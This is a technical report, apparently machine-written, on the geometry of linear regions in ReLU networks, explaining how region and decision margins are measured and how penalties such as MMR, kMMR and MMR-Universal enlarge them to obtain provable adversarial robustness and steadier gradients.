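# Training ReLU networks to have larger linear regions around data points

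## Linear regions and the reasons for enlarging them

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear unit, the function max(0, t), to a weighted sum of their inputs. It is among the most common designs in machine learning. The network divides its input space into flat-sided pieces, called linear regions, and computes an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on each one.

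In an ordinarily trained classifier, the region around a real input is usually tiny. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, and found a median distance of about 0.0006 from a test image to the edge of its region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing one pixel by one grey level moves the image several times that distance. No two of the 10,000 test images shared a region. Researchers have since devised training methods that enlarge the regions around data, some to make robustness provable and others to make a network's derivatives steadier.

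### From one unit to one affine formula

A hidden unit computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. If the pre-activation is positive, the unit is on and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off for that input. While the pattern stays fixed, the network has no nonlinearity, because each unit either always outputs its pre-activation or always outputs zero.

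Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃. For an input x, let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. The output is then

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out gives

f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input coordinate. The second is the constant term. Both depend on x only through the masks D₁ and D₂, so all inputs with the same activation pattern get the same formula. Every hidden unit's pre-activation is also affine in x while the pattern holds, as can be seen by stopping the multiplication partway. Each unit therefore contributes one linear inequality, depending on whether its pre-activation is positive,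 and the inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polytope. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, point out that a forward pass is enough to obtain these formulas, with little overhead.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. W₁ has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). W₂ has rows (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). W₃ is the single row (1, −1, 1). At the input (1, 2), the first-layer pre-activations are 1, 2 and −2, so the units are on, on and off. The second-layer pre-activations are 1, 2 and 0, so the units are again on, on and off, since zero counts as off. The product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ is (−1,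 0), and the network computes −x₁ throughout the wedge where x₁ is positive and x₂ is greater than x₁.

Six units allow 64 on/off combinations, but only seven occur in this network, and two of those occur only on half-lines, which have no area. The network computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)), which has three affine pieces. Three of the five regions with area share the formula −x₂, so moving an input from one of them to the next switches units on or off without changing the formula.

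Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent meanings of "linear region" in the literature and traced some confusion, and a few minor errors, to the differences. In this report, a linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, and an activation boundary is where some hidden unit's pre-activation is zero. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that these regions are convex and notes that the same formula may continue into an adjoining region, so the distance to the edge of a region is a lower bound on how far the formula holds. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) assumes that two regions differing in a single unit have different slopes, and describes this as true for all weights outside a set of measure zero. If that assumption is right, adjoining regions rarely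 share a formula in trained networks.

Much of the older literature counts regions over the whole input space to gauge how complicated a function the network can express. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is intractable, under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, deciding whether there is more than one region is already NP-hard. Training methods that enlarge regions avoid this difficulty because they work only with the region around each training input, whose activation pattern can be found by running the network once.

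### Distances, attacks, proofs and explanations

The size of a region depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. In the example above, the distance from the point (1, 2) to the line x₁ = x₂ is 1 in ℓ1, about 0.71 in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ∞. Each ℓp norm has a dual norm ℓq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. If an input moves by at most ε in ℓp, a linear function with gradient w changes by at most ε times the ℓq norm of w, which is why the dual norm is the right one for gradients.

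An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen so that the network misclassifies it. Adversarial training tries to prevent these errors by training on such inputs. Each training step searches within a set radius ε of a training input for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then updates the weights on the perturbed input. The search usually takes repeated gradient steps and projects each result back into the ball of radius ε.

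A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the network's prediction at an input. Resistance to known attacks is not such a proof, because a better attack may be found. The robust test error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after some allowed perturbation. The share that are misclassified or successfully attacked is a lower bound on this error, and the share that are misclassified or have no certificate is an upper bound.

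The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust error can be very wide. Croce and colleagues adversarially trained a convolutional network on MNIST and tested it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The lower bound was 3.0% because hardly any attack worked, while the upper bound was 100% because the verifiers could not certify any of the 1,000 images tested. With ordinary training, the lower bound was 74.0%.

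Derivatives also matter because a gradient explanation accounts for a prediction by the derivative of the output with respect to each input coordinate, for instance by highlighting the pixels with the largest derivatives. The derivative is constant inside a linear region but can jump across an activation boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to compute every such jump along a straight line. On three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the line from a black image to a test image had an average of about 2,600 to 14,000 linear pieces, depending on the network. Integrated gradients, a popular explanation method, averages the derivative along this kind of line, and the usual way of choosing how many points to sample gave results 25–45% off the exact value.

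### Two aims, one geometry

The first aim of enlarging linear regions was to prove that small perturbations cannot change a network's prediction. Croce and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2018, started from the fact that the smallest adversarial perturbation is easy to find for a linear classifier but very hard to find for a neural network in general. Within the linear region around an input, though, a ReLU network is a linear classifier. The region margin is the distance from the input to the nearest activation boundary, and the decision margin is the distance at which the region's affine function would change the predicted class. If the decision margin is smaller, it equals the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If the region margin is smaller, the prediction is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation below that size.

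The guarantee holds for any ReLU network, but ordinary training produces regions so small that the guarantee is useless. The proposed solution is to enlarge the regions during training with the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR), which penalizes small region margins and small decision margins.

Lee and colleagues wanted stable derivatives instead. They objected that people draw explanations from a gradient that may be quite different at a very close input. They worked at the same time as Croce's team, acknowledged the overlap, and arrived at essentially the same calculation of the region margin. Their penalty, ROLL (Robust Local Linearity), is a smoother variant of the margin meant to keep gradients constant over larger regions. It doesn't use class labels, since a derivative can be stable even around an input that the network misclassifies. MMR does need them, since there is no point in pushing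 a decision boundary away from a misclassified input.

### Region size, gradient size and decision distance

A large region, a small gradient and a distant decision boundary are different properties that are easy to confuse. Multiplying the weights and biases of a trained classifier's last layer by 1,000 makes every gradient of its class scores 1,000 times larger, but moves no activation boundary and changes no prediction. Adding a constant to one class's score instead shifts the decision boundaries without changing the regions or gradients. Inserting a hidden unit that switches on right beside an input, with a nearly zero weight in the output, shrinks that input's region to almost nothing but barely changes the network's outputs.

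Lee and colleagues note that a stable gradient can be large or small, and that a large gradient is likely to help an attacker whether or not it is stable.

Robust networks with small regions exist in practice too. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) call a ReLU stable at an input if its pre-activation keeps its sign under every allowed perturbation. A single unstable ReLU means the region ends inside the allowed radius. One of their MNIST networks had about 278 unstable ReLUs per test input at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. About 61 of those were in the first layer, where the range of a pre-activation is easy to compute exactly, so that count is not the result of loose bounds. An exact verifier still proved 91.58% of the test inputs robust, which means their predictions stayed the same across many activation boundaries.

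What small regions clearly do damage is the proof. Another network from the same experiments, with adversarial training and nothing else, kept 95.04% accuracy under attack. It had about 1,518 unstable ReLUs per input, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of the 100 images tried, with an hour allowed for each. (That network also had denser weights, which slow a verifier down as well.)

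Crossing a boundary may not change the gradient much either. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured local nonlinearity, the departure of a function from its first-order approximation within a ball around an input. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks stayed close to linear out to the full training radius. A ball of that radius is much larger than the linear region and contains many boundaries, but the slopes on either side of them were nearly the same. In ordinary networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the line from an image to its adversarial counterpart and found that the gradients along it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average.

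Still, the properties tend to appear together, so they are easy to confuse. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarges the regions around test images, though not around random points, even though no term in the loss rewards larger regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line in robustly trained networks. They left open whether fewer pieces cause robustness, robustness causes fewer pieces, or something else causes both. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports that networks trained for certification also have less fragmented loss surfaces.

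Theory partly links large linear regions to small gradients. Patel and Montúfar define local complexity as the average density of activation boundaries near the data, after adding a little random noise to the biases. They proved that, up to constants and correction terms, low local complexity implies a small average gradient over the data. But one of those constants measures how strongly the later layers can amplify a change, and training can alter it. Multiplying the last layer by 1,000 increases this constant, so the theorem allows a network to have both large regions and steep gradients. Patel and Montúfar also warn that the relation during training is more complex than their bound.

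Ordinary training does not reliably enlarge linear regions over time. In the experiments in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), an upper bound on the number of regions near a data point fell during the first several epochs and then rose. Patel and Montúfar describe work by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions dropped very late in training, as adversarial robustness improved. Getting large regions at a predictable point in training therefore requires a loss that explicitly encourages them.

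A practitioner can start by measuring the region margin on held-out inputs before changing anything, then choose a penalty that suits the aim, such as a certificate, a constant gradient, or a network that is close to linear over a useful radius. The next step is to train a network with that penalty, alongside a comparison network that differs only in the penalty. To check whether enlarging the regions had the intended effect, the two networks can then be compared on upper and lower bounds on robust test error, the stability of gradient explanations under small perturbations, and clean error, which is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network gets wrong.

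## Measuring how far a data point is from the edge of its region

Every pre-activation is affine within a linear region, so we can find the region margin by computing the distance from the data point to a hyperplane for each hidden unit.

### The margin formula

Let z be a hidden unit's pre-activation at the input and g its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to the input coordinates. Moving the input by δ changes the pre-activation to z + g·δ, so the unit reaches its activation boundary when g·δ = −z. Hölder's inequality limits what a short move can do: |g·δ| is at most ‖g‖q times ‖δ‖p, where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. Any move that reaches the boundary therefore has an ℓp length of at least |z| / ‖g‖q, and some move attains this bound exactly. In ℓ2 that move runs straight along the gradient or against it. In ℓ∞ it shifts every coordinate by the same amount, up or down, and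 in ℓ1 it puts the whole change into the coordinate with the largest derivative. Taking the nearest boundary gives the formula that Croce and colleagues prove for general ℓp norms:

region margin at x = minimum over hidden units j of |zⱼ(x)| / ‖∇zⱼ(x)‖q

A unit whose gradient is zero cannot switch inside the region, so code that computes the minimum should skip it.

The activation boundary of a unit in a later layer can bend where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit, because the formula for the later unit's pre-activation changes there. Regions also end at the earlier unit's boundary, so the later unit's boundary is flat within any one region. The margin formula extends each flat piece into an infinite hyperplane, parts of which may lie where the unit does not switch.

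These phantom parts do not affect the minimum. No first-layer unit can switch inside the ball around x whose radius is the smallest ratio, so the second-layer pre-activations keep their affine formulas there. No second-layer unit can switch either, then, and the same argument applies to each later layer. All the formulas still hold where the ball touches the nearest hyperplane, so the actual pre-activation of that hyperplane's unit is zero at that point and the region ends there.

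For the same reason, the margin formula can include every unit and still give the correct distance, without identifying which hyperplanes are actual faces of the region. Many are not, as Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, which uses the number of faces as a measure of a region's shape. Finding the faces exactly is slow, because the method in Zhang and Wu (2020), *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, solves one linear program per hidden unit, in sequence.

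Dividing by the gradient norm also removes an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function and no boundary moves. The unit's pre-activation and gradient both grow tenfold, so the size of the pre-activation alone doesn't tell us the distance, but the ratio stays the same.

The same formula works for leaky ReLUs, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, adds boundaries where a different value becomes the largest. Lee and colleagues count N − 1 extra inequalities for a pooling unit with N inputs, and suggest using average-pooling or strided convolutions instead.

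### A network with three hidden units

A small network shows how the region margin, the decision margin and the true distance to a change of class can all differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three ReLU units with outputs a₁, a₂ and a₃. The first two units form the first layer and have pre-activations x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂. The third unit forms the second layer and has pre-activation a₁ − 2a₂ + 0.8. The network predicts class A when the score difference a₁ + a₃ − 0.2 is positive and class B when it is negative.

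At the input (1, 0.5), all three units are on. Throughout the region containing this input, substituting the first two formulas into the third gives −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.2 for the third unit's pre-activation.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Gradient | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
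| Third | 0.3 | (−1, 3) | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

The third unit sets the region margin, which is 0.095 in ℓ2 and 0.075 in ℓ∞. The nearest boundary point in ℓ2 is (1.03, 0.41), where the first two units are still on, so the third unit's hyperplane is a real boundary there. This unit is nearest mainly because its gradient is more than twice as long as the others'.

Within the region, the score difference is 4x₂ − 1.4, which equals 0.6 at (1, 0.5). This formula reaches zero at x₂ = 0.35, so the decision margin is 0.15. But the point (1, 0.35) lies outside the region. The third unit is off there, so the actual score difference is 0.15 and the network still predicts class A. The nearest point where the class changes is (0.85, 0.35), at a distance of 0.212. Because the decision margin exceeds the region margin of 0.095, the calculation guarantees only that no ℓ2 change shorter than 0.095 alters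 the prediction.

The decision margin was too small in this case, but it can also be far too large. Suppose a network with one input has a score difference of 1 − 0.1x up to x = 0.5, where a hidden unit switches on and the slope changes to −10. For a data point at x = 0, the region's formula puts the decision boundary at x = 10. The true boundary is at x = 0.595, just beyond the region margin of 0.5.

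The region margin depends only on the nearest edge, so a point in a large region can still have a small margin. In the example, moving from (1, 0.5) in the direction (2, 1) increases all three pre-activations, so the input stays in its region however far it moves.

### Other measures and what they cost

Researchers use several other measures, either because the exact margin takes too much computation or because they want to know about more than the nearest edge.

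One measure is the distance to the edge along a chosen direction. Regions are convex, so if a point further along that direction has the same activation pattern as the input, every point in between does too. Lee and colleagues increase the distance until the pattern changes, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the edge until it is shorter than 10⁻⁷. Each step takes one forward pass and no gradients. In the three-unit network, moving straight down from (1, 0.5) reaches the edge after 0.1.

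The same search gives the ℓ1 region margin. An ℓ1 ball in D dimensions has only 2D corners, each reached by changing one coordinate up or down. The region is convex, so if all the corners share the input's activation pattern, the whole ball is inside the region. In the example, the distances along the four axis directions are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so the ℓ1 margin is 0.1, as in the table. An ℓ∞ ball has 2ᴰ corners, too many to check for any image, so the formula with gradients is the practical way to compute the ℓ∞ margin.

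Counting the distinct regions among a set of test inputs requires no search. Lee and colleagues count connected regions with the same formula as one, and use the number of distinct activation patterns as an upper bound and the number of distinct Jacobians as a lower bound. The count takes little compute but soon stops being informative, because once every test input has its own region, it doesn't change as the regions shrink further.

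A third approach perturbs the input and compares activation patterns. Roth and colleagues add random noise of increasing size and plot the share of activations that stay the same. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) counts the units that differ, and notes that with one hidden layer this count equals the number of boundaries between two inputs. With more layers, the count can be too low. On the straight line from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.12) in the example, the third unit switches off and then on again, while the first switches off and stays off. The line crosses three boundaries, but the patterns at its ends differ in only one unit.

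Random noise is also a poor way to find the nearest edge. In D dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√D of its length along any given direction. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, noise must be about 28 times as long as the region margin to reach the nearest boundary. With 268,203 inputs, the factor is over 500. Noise can therefore leave nearly all of a network's ReLUs in the same on/off state even when a boundary is very close to the data point.

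Roth and colleagues also measure the deviation from the linear approximation. They take the network's last hidden layer at a perturbed input and subtract the value predicted from the Jacobian at the original input. The deviation is zero when the perturbed input is in the same region as the original. At (1, 0.35) in the example, the region's formula gives a score difference of 0 but the actual difference is 0.15, which is the deviation. They measure it along random and adversarial directions, using the adversarial ones as a stand-in for the directions in which the approximation is worst.

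Lee and colleagues needed such a measure for photographs of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 inputs. They found the exact ℓ1 and ℓ2 margins impractical to compute without a cluster of GPUs, so they measured how much the gradient changes within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/256. They estimated the average change from 8,000 random points per image. They searched for the largest change with a genetic algorithm, because an ordinary gradient search needs second derivatives, which are either zero or undefined in a piecewise linear network. The genetic algorithm can miss the point with the largest change, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

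| Measure | Work for one input | Feasible at 268,203 inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact region margin | Gradients of all hidden units | Not on a single GPU |
| Distance along one direction | About two dozen forward passes | Yes |
| ℓ1 margin from corners | A search in each of 536,406 directions | Not on a single GPU |
| Distinct regions in a test set | One forward pass, plus a Jacobian for the lower bound | Yes, but often uninformative |
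| Share of activations kept | One extra forward pass per noise sample | Yes |
| Deviation from linear approximation | One forward pass and one directional derivative per perturbation | Yes |
| Change in gradient within a ball | One gradient per sampled point | Yes, for a subset of images |

The last two measures depend on the scale of the network's outputs, so anyone comparing two networks should first divide them by the size of the original gradient or of the output being approximated.

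### Region sizes after ordinary training

Lee and colleagues found a median ℓ2 margin of 0.0006 on MNIST, using a network with four hidden layers of 300 units and 98% accuracy. They normalized the images before training but converted the margins back to the original scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Without the conversion, the median would have been about 0.002. A quarter of the 10,000 test images had margins of 0.0003 or less, and the largest margin was 0.0091.

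The median ℓ1 margin was 0.0053. Changing one pixel by one grey level has a length of 0.0039 in either norm, so for a typical image no such change leaves the region, even though it is more than six times as long as the ℓ2 margin. The shortest changes in ℓ2 that leave the region alter many pixels, each by far less than one grey level. Images with large ℓ1 margins also tended to have large ℓ2 margins, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98.

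Regions that are extremely narrow in some directions may be very long in others. Zhang and Wu trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, with pixel values from −1 to 1. For each of 1,000 test images and each class, they searched the image's region for the point where the network gives that class the highest probability. The farthest of these points was at an average ℓ2 distance of 26.35 from the image at the higher of two learning rates, and 23.81 at the lower. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these distances would be about 13 and 12, roughly 20,000 times the median margin in Lee's network. This ratio is only a rough guide because the networks differ.

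Some of these regions contain points from several classes. At the lower learning rate, the average region around a test image included points from 8.8 of the ten classes, compared with 1.1 at the higher rate, though both networks had about 98% test accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales pre-activations during training, cut the average distance to 14.90 and 7.61 at the two rates. Ordinary training choices can therefore change the regions a lot with little effect on accuracy.

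Zhang and Wu used distance because computing a region's volume is intractable in high dimensions. When a network has only two inputs, volume is easy to estimate with a grid, as *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) does on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Of the four training methods it compares, ordinary supervised classification produced the most regions, and self-distillation, in which a network learns from another version of itself, produced the largest on average.

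Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, count boundary crossings near the data in larger models, using a method from Humayun and colleagues. They place 24 points around an input, one at each end of 12 perpendicular axes, and count the units whose pre-activations are positive at some points and negative at others. At a radius of 0.005, the count was about 48 for a small vision transformer, 12 for a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and 2,483 for Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The models differ in size and inputs, so their counts are not comparable. They are also not exact counts of linear regions, because attention and normalization layers are not piecewise linear.

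In all three models, a few very large hidden values helped keep the count of nearby boundaries low. Setting the four largest to zero in the small GPT raised the count from 12 to 43, whereas zeroing four random ones barely changed it. Zeroing the four largest also reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%. But clean accuracy fell too, from 63% to 26%, so the intervention damaged the network in other ways, and the loss of robustness may not be due to the nearby boundaries. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, the count fell during training as adversarial accuracy rose, but this is only a correlation.

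Training also affects boundaries differently in different parts of the input space. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) counts activation switches along lines between held-out data points. A formula predicted the counts accurately at random initialization. Training then changed the counts very differently on lines between inputs of the same class and lines between inputs of different classes, so an average over all pairs would hide part of the effect.

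### Boundaries that barely change the slope

The exact margin treats every boundary the same, however little the gradient of the network's output changes there. When an input crosses a unit's activation boundary, that gradient changes by the unit's gradient times its outgoing weight. In the three-unit network, the third unit's gradient is (−1, 3) and its outgoing weight is 1, so crossing its boundary changes the gradient of the score difference from (0, 4) to (1, 1). If the outgoing weight were 0.01, the gradient would change only from (0.99, 1.03) to (1, 1). The region margin would be 0.095 in both cases.

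Neighbouring regions in trained networks often have similar slopes. Zhang and Wu sampled regions within 0.2 of each of 1,000 MNIST test images, along directions that leave the differences between class scores unchanged under the region's own formula. The gradients of the difference between the two highest scores pointed in similar directions across these regions, slightly less so with batch normalization. Zhang and Wu caution, citing earlier work, that this similarity falls rapidly as networks get deeper.

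Local complexity, Patel and Montúfar's measure of boundary density, partly corrects for this by leaving out units with no active path to the output. Their formula gives a unit more weight when its gradient is large and its pre-activation is close to zero, the same conditions that make a region margin small. But a unit with a tiny outgoing weight still counts in full, so a high density of boundaries need not mean that the slope changes much. Checking this requires measuring the change in gradient or the deviation from the linear approximation directly.

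## Penalties that push activation boundaries away

MMR, the penalty that Croce and colleagues designed, rests on a theorem about the region margin and the decision margin.

### What the two margins prove

Let B be an input's region margin and D its decision margin, both measured in the same ℓp norm. The theorem has two cases:

- If B ≤ D, no perturbation shorter than B changes the predicted class.
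- If D ≤ B, the smallest perturbation that changes the class has length exactly D.

Suppose first that B ≤ D. If an input moves by less than B, its activation pattern stays the same, so the network still computes the same affine function. That function gives the same class for every move shorter than D, which includes every move shorter than B. Beyond B the network may compute a different affine function, so B is only a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

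Suppose that D ≤ B. The nearest point where the region's affine function ties two classes is at distance D. This point lies inside the region or on its edge, where the network and the affine function agree, so the network also ties them there. Any shorter move stays inside the region and on the same side of the decision boundary, so no closer tie exists.

In the three-unit network from the previous section, the first case applies at (1, 0.5), where the ℓ2 region margin is 0.095 and the decision margin is 0.15. The second case applies at (0.8, 0.4), where the third unit's boundary is 0.063 away and the decision margin is 0.05. The network's nearest tie is at (0.8, 0.35), so the margin of 0.05 is exact.

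When the theorem gives only a lower bound, examining the region across the nearest activation boundary can improve it. Croce and colleagues flip the entry for that boundary's unit in the activation pattern, recompute the affine formulas, and look for a decision boundary in the new region. They then repeat this for the next-nearest activation boundary, up to a limit of five neighbouring regions. At (1, 0.5), checking one region is enough. With the third unit off, the score difference is x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, which reaches zero at a distance of 0.212. The other two activation boundaries are 0.354 away, so no unexamined region can contain a closer change of class, and 0.212 is exact. GeoCert, the algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), finds the largest ball around an input on which the class stays the same, even if the ball covers many regions.

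Accounting for pixel limits also helps. The shortest move to a boundary may give some pixels values below 0 or above 1, which no real image has. Croce and colleagues found that ruling out such moves raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

### The Maximum Margin Regularizer

To treat correct and wrong predictions differently, MMR uses a signed decision margin. For a training input x with true class y, it is

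signed decision margin = minimum over other classes s of (f_y(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_s(x)‖q

Here f_y and f_s are the class scores. The result is positive if the network classifies x correctly and negative if it does not. Writing D± for the signed decision margin, the penalty is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − B/γB) + max(0, 1 − D±/γD)

where γB and γD are thresholds that the user chooses. Each term is a hinge: it is zero once the margin reaches its threshold and rises in a straight line as the margin shrinks. The first term cannot exceed 1, because B is never negative. The second exceeds 1 for every misclassified input, so MMR always penalizes mistakes.

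For the earlier input (1, 0.5), with class A as the correct label and both thresholds at 0.15, the region term is 1 − 0.095/0.15 = 0.37. The decision margin equals its threshold, so the decision term is zero and the total penalty is 0.37. If the correct label were B, the signed decision margin would be −0.15 and the decision term would be 2.

Raising the second-layer bias from 0.8 to 1.0 removes the penalty of 0.37. The third unit's pre-activation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while its gradient stays the same, so the distance from the data point to the unit's boundary grows from 0.095 to 0.158. The decision margin grows from 0.15 to 0.2, and both margins now exceed the threshold.

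This change improves provable robustness far more than actual robustness. The certified radius grows by two thirds, from 0.095 to 0.158, while the true distance to the nearest change of class grows only from 0.212 to 0.224.

Training can also enlarge the margin by shrinking the gradient in its denominator. If the third unit's weight on the second unit changes from −2 to −1 and the bias stays at 0.8, the pre-activation rises to 0.8 and the gradient shrinks from (−1, 3) to (0, 2), so the boundary moves out to a distance of 0.4 from the point. Smaller weights often have this effect, which may be one reason Croce and colleagues saw unusually sparse filters in their MMR-trained convolutional networks, especially in the second layer.

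Early in training, the decision margin is rarely exact, but Croce and colleagues argue that it is still a useful proxy because its denominator estimates how quickly the difference between two class scores changes near the input. They note that earlier work used a similar decision term as a loss without deriving it from a guarantee. In their experiments, the decision term alone did not produce good certificates.

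Setting γD below γB penalizes small region margins more strongly, so the theorem's exact case applies to more inputs.

#### Moving many boundaries at once

Penalizing only the nearest boundary makes training slow. For each training input, the region term then depends on a single hidden unit's boundary, even if hundreds of others are inside the threshold. The penalty switches to another boundary only when that one becomes the nearest. Until then, an update can also pull the other boundaries closer, because the term ignores them.

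Croce and colleagues therefore average the hinge over the kB nearest activation boundaries and the kD nearest decision boundaries:

kMMR(x) = (1/kB) Σ max(0, 1 − Bᵢ/γB) + (1/kD) Σ max(0, 1 − Dᵢ/γD)

Bᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest activation boundary, and Dᵢ is the signed distance to the i-th nearest decision boundary. In the three-unit example with γB = 0.4, the activation terms are 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.33. Because all three terms are positive, one update can move all three boundaries. If the penalty used only the nearest boundary, which belongs to the third unit, it would not directly push the first two units' boundaries away until the third unit's boundary was 0.354 away.

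Moving many boundaries also helps with certificates that cover several regions, since these depend on more than the nearest boundary. It helps with verification too, because many verification programs work well only if most hidden units keep their on/off state throughout the allowed radius. However, only the distance to the nearest boundary is certain to be exact, because the more distant hyperplanes may include parts where no unit switches.

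The training loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the correct class, plus λ times the average kMMR over the training inputs. kB gradually falls during training so that the penalty concentrates on the nearest boundaries. On a toy problem with 128 points in the plane, a network with 100 hidden units had visibly larger regions around the points when trained with MMR than without it.

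Other penalties are based on related certificates. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* suggests one based on its simplex certificate, which is differentiable and takes little compute even for deep networks, but leaves the penalty to future work. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (2019) uses a flat-sided envelope to bound the area around an input that contains no adversarial examples. Its penalty directly encourages a larger envelope, the set that matters for the certificate, whereas MMR enlarges the linear region.

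### Covering every norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞

MMR enlarges margins in one chosen norm, which may give little protection in another. With 784 inputs, the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.316 has radius 0.011. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked normally trained networks within an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball. None of the adversarial examples found in one ball lay inside the other.

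Their penalty, MMR-Universal, applies kMMR in ℓ1 and in ℓ∞ together:

MMR-Universal(x) = λ₁ kMMR₁(x) + λ∞ kMMR∞(x)

The ℓ1 part uses one threshold, γ₁, for both activation and decision boundaries, and the ℓ∞ part uses γ∞ in the same way. The decision terms average over all wrong classes. No term measures distance in ℓ2 or any other norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because large ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins already guarantee margins in those norms.

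Suppose that the class does not change within either the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 or the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around a 784-pixel image. A perturbation could leave both balls by changing one pixel by slightly more than 0.1 and spreading a total change of 0.9 over the other 783 pixels. Its ℓ2 length would be about 0.105, so without further information, the two balls together guarantee an ℓ2 radius barely larger than the 0.1 that the ℓ∞ ball guarantees by itself.

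This cannot happen within a single linear region. Linear regions are convex, so a region that contains both balls also contains their convex hull, the smallest convex set that includes them both. Within the region, each decision boundary is a hyperplane. If both balls lie on the same side of each hyperplane, so does their hull, and the classifier makes the same prediction throughout the hull, which contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.316.

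The number 0.316 is a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to any hyperplane that does not cut into an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 or an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. Let the balls have radii ε₁ and ε∞, and let the hyperplane consist of the perturbations δ with w·δ = c, where c is positive. Because the hyperplane does not cut into the ℓ1 ball, c is at least ε₁‖w‖∞, and because it does not cut into the ℓ∞ ball, c is at least ε∞‖w‖₁. For any vector, ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞, which here is at most c²/(ε₁ε∞). The ℓ2 distance to the hyperplane, c/‖w‖₂, is therefore at least √(ε₁ε∞), which is √0.1 ≈ 0.316 for radii of 1 and 0.1.

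The same argument for a general ℓp norm gives a radius of at least ε₁^(1/p) × ε∞^(1−1/p), which moves smoothly from ε₁ at p = 1 towards ε∞ as p grows. Croce and Hein derive the exact radius:

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and q is the exponent of the dual norm. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the exact radius equals the simpler bound. The formula applies when neither ball contains the other.

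The hull's guarantee does not depend on the number of input dimensions, but the guarantee from the union of the two balls gets worse as dimensions are added, so the hull's advantage grows. The hull's ℓ2 radius is up to about 3.8 times the union's for MNIST images and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10 images.

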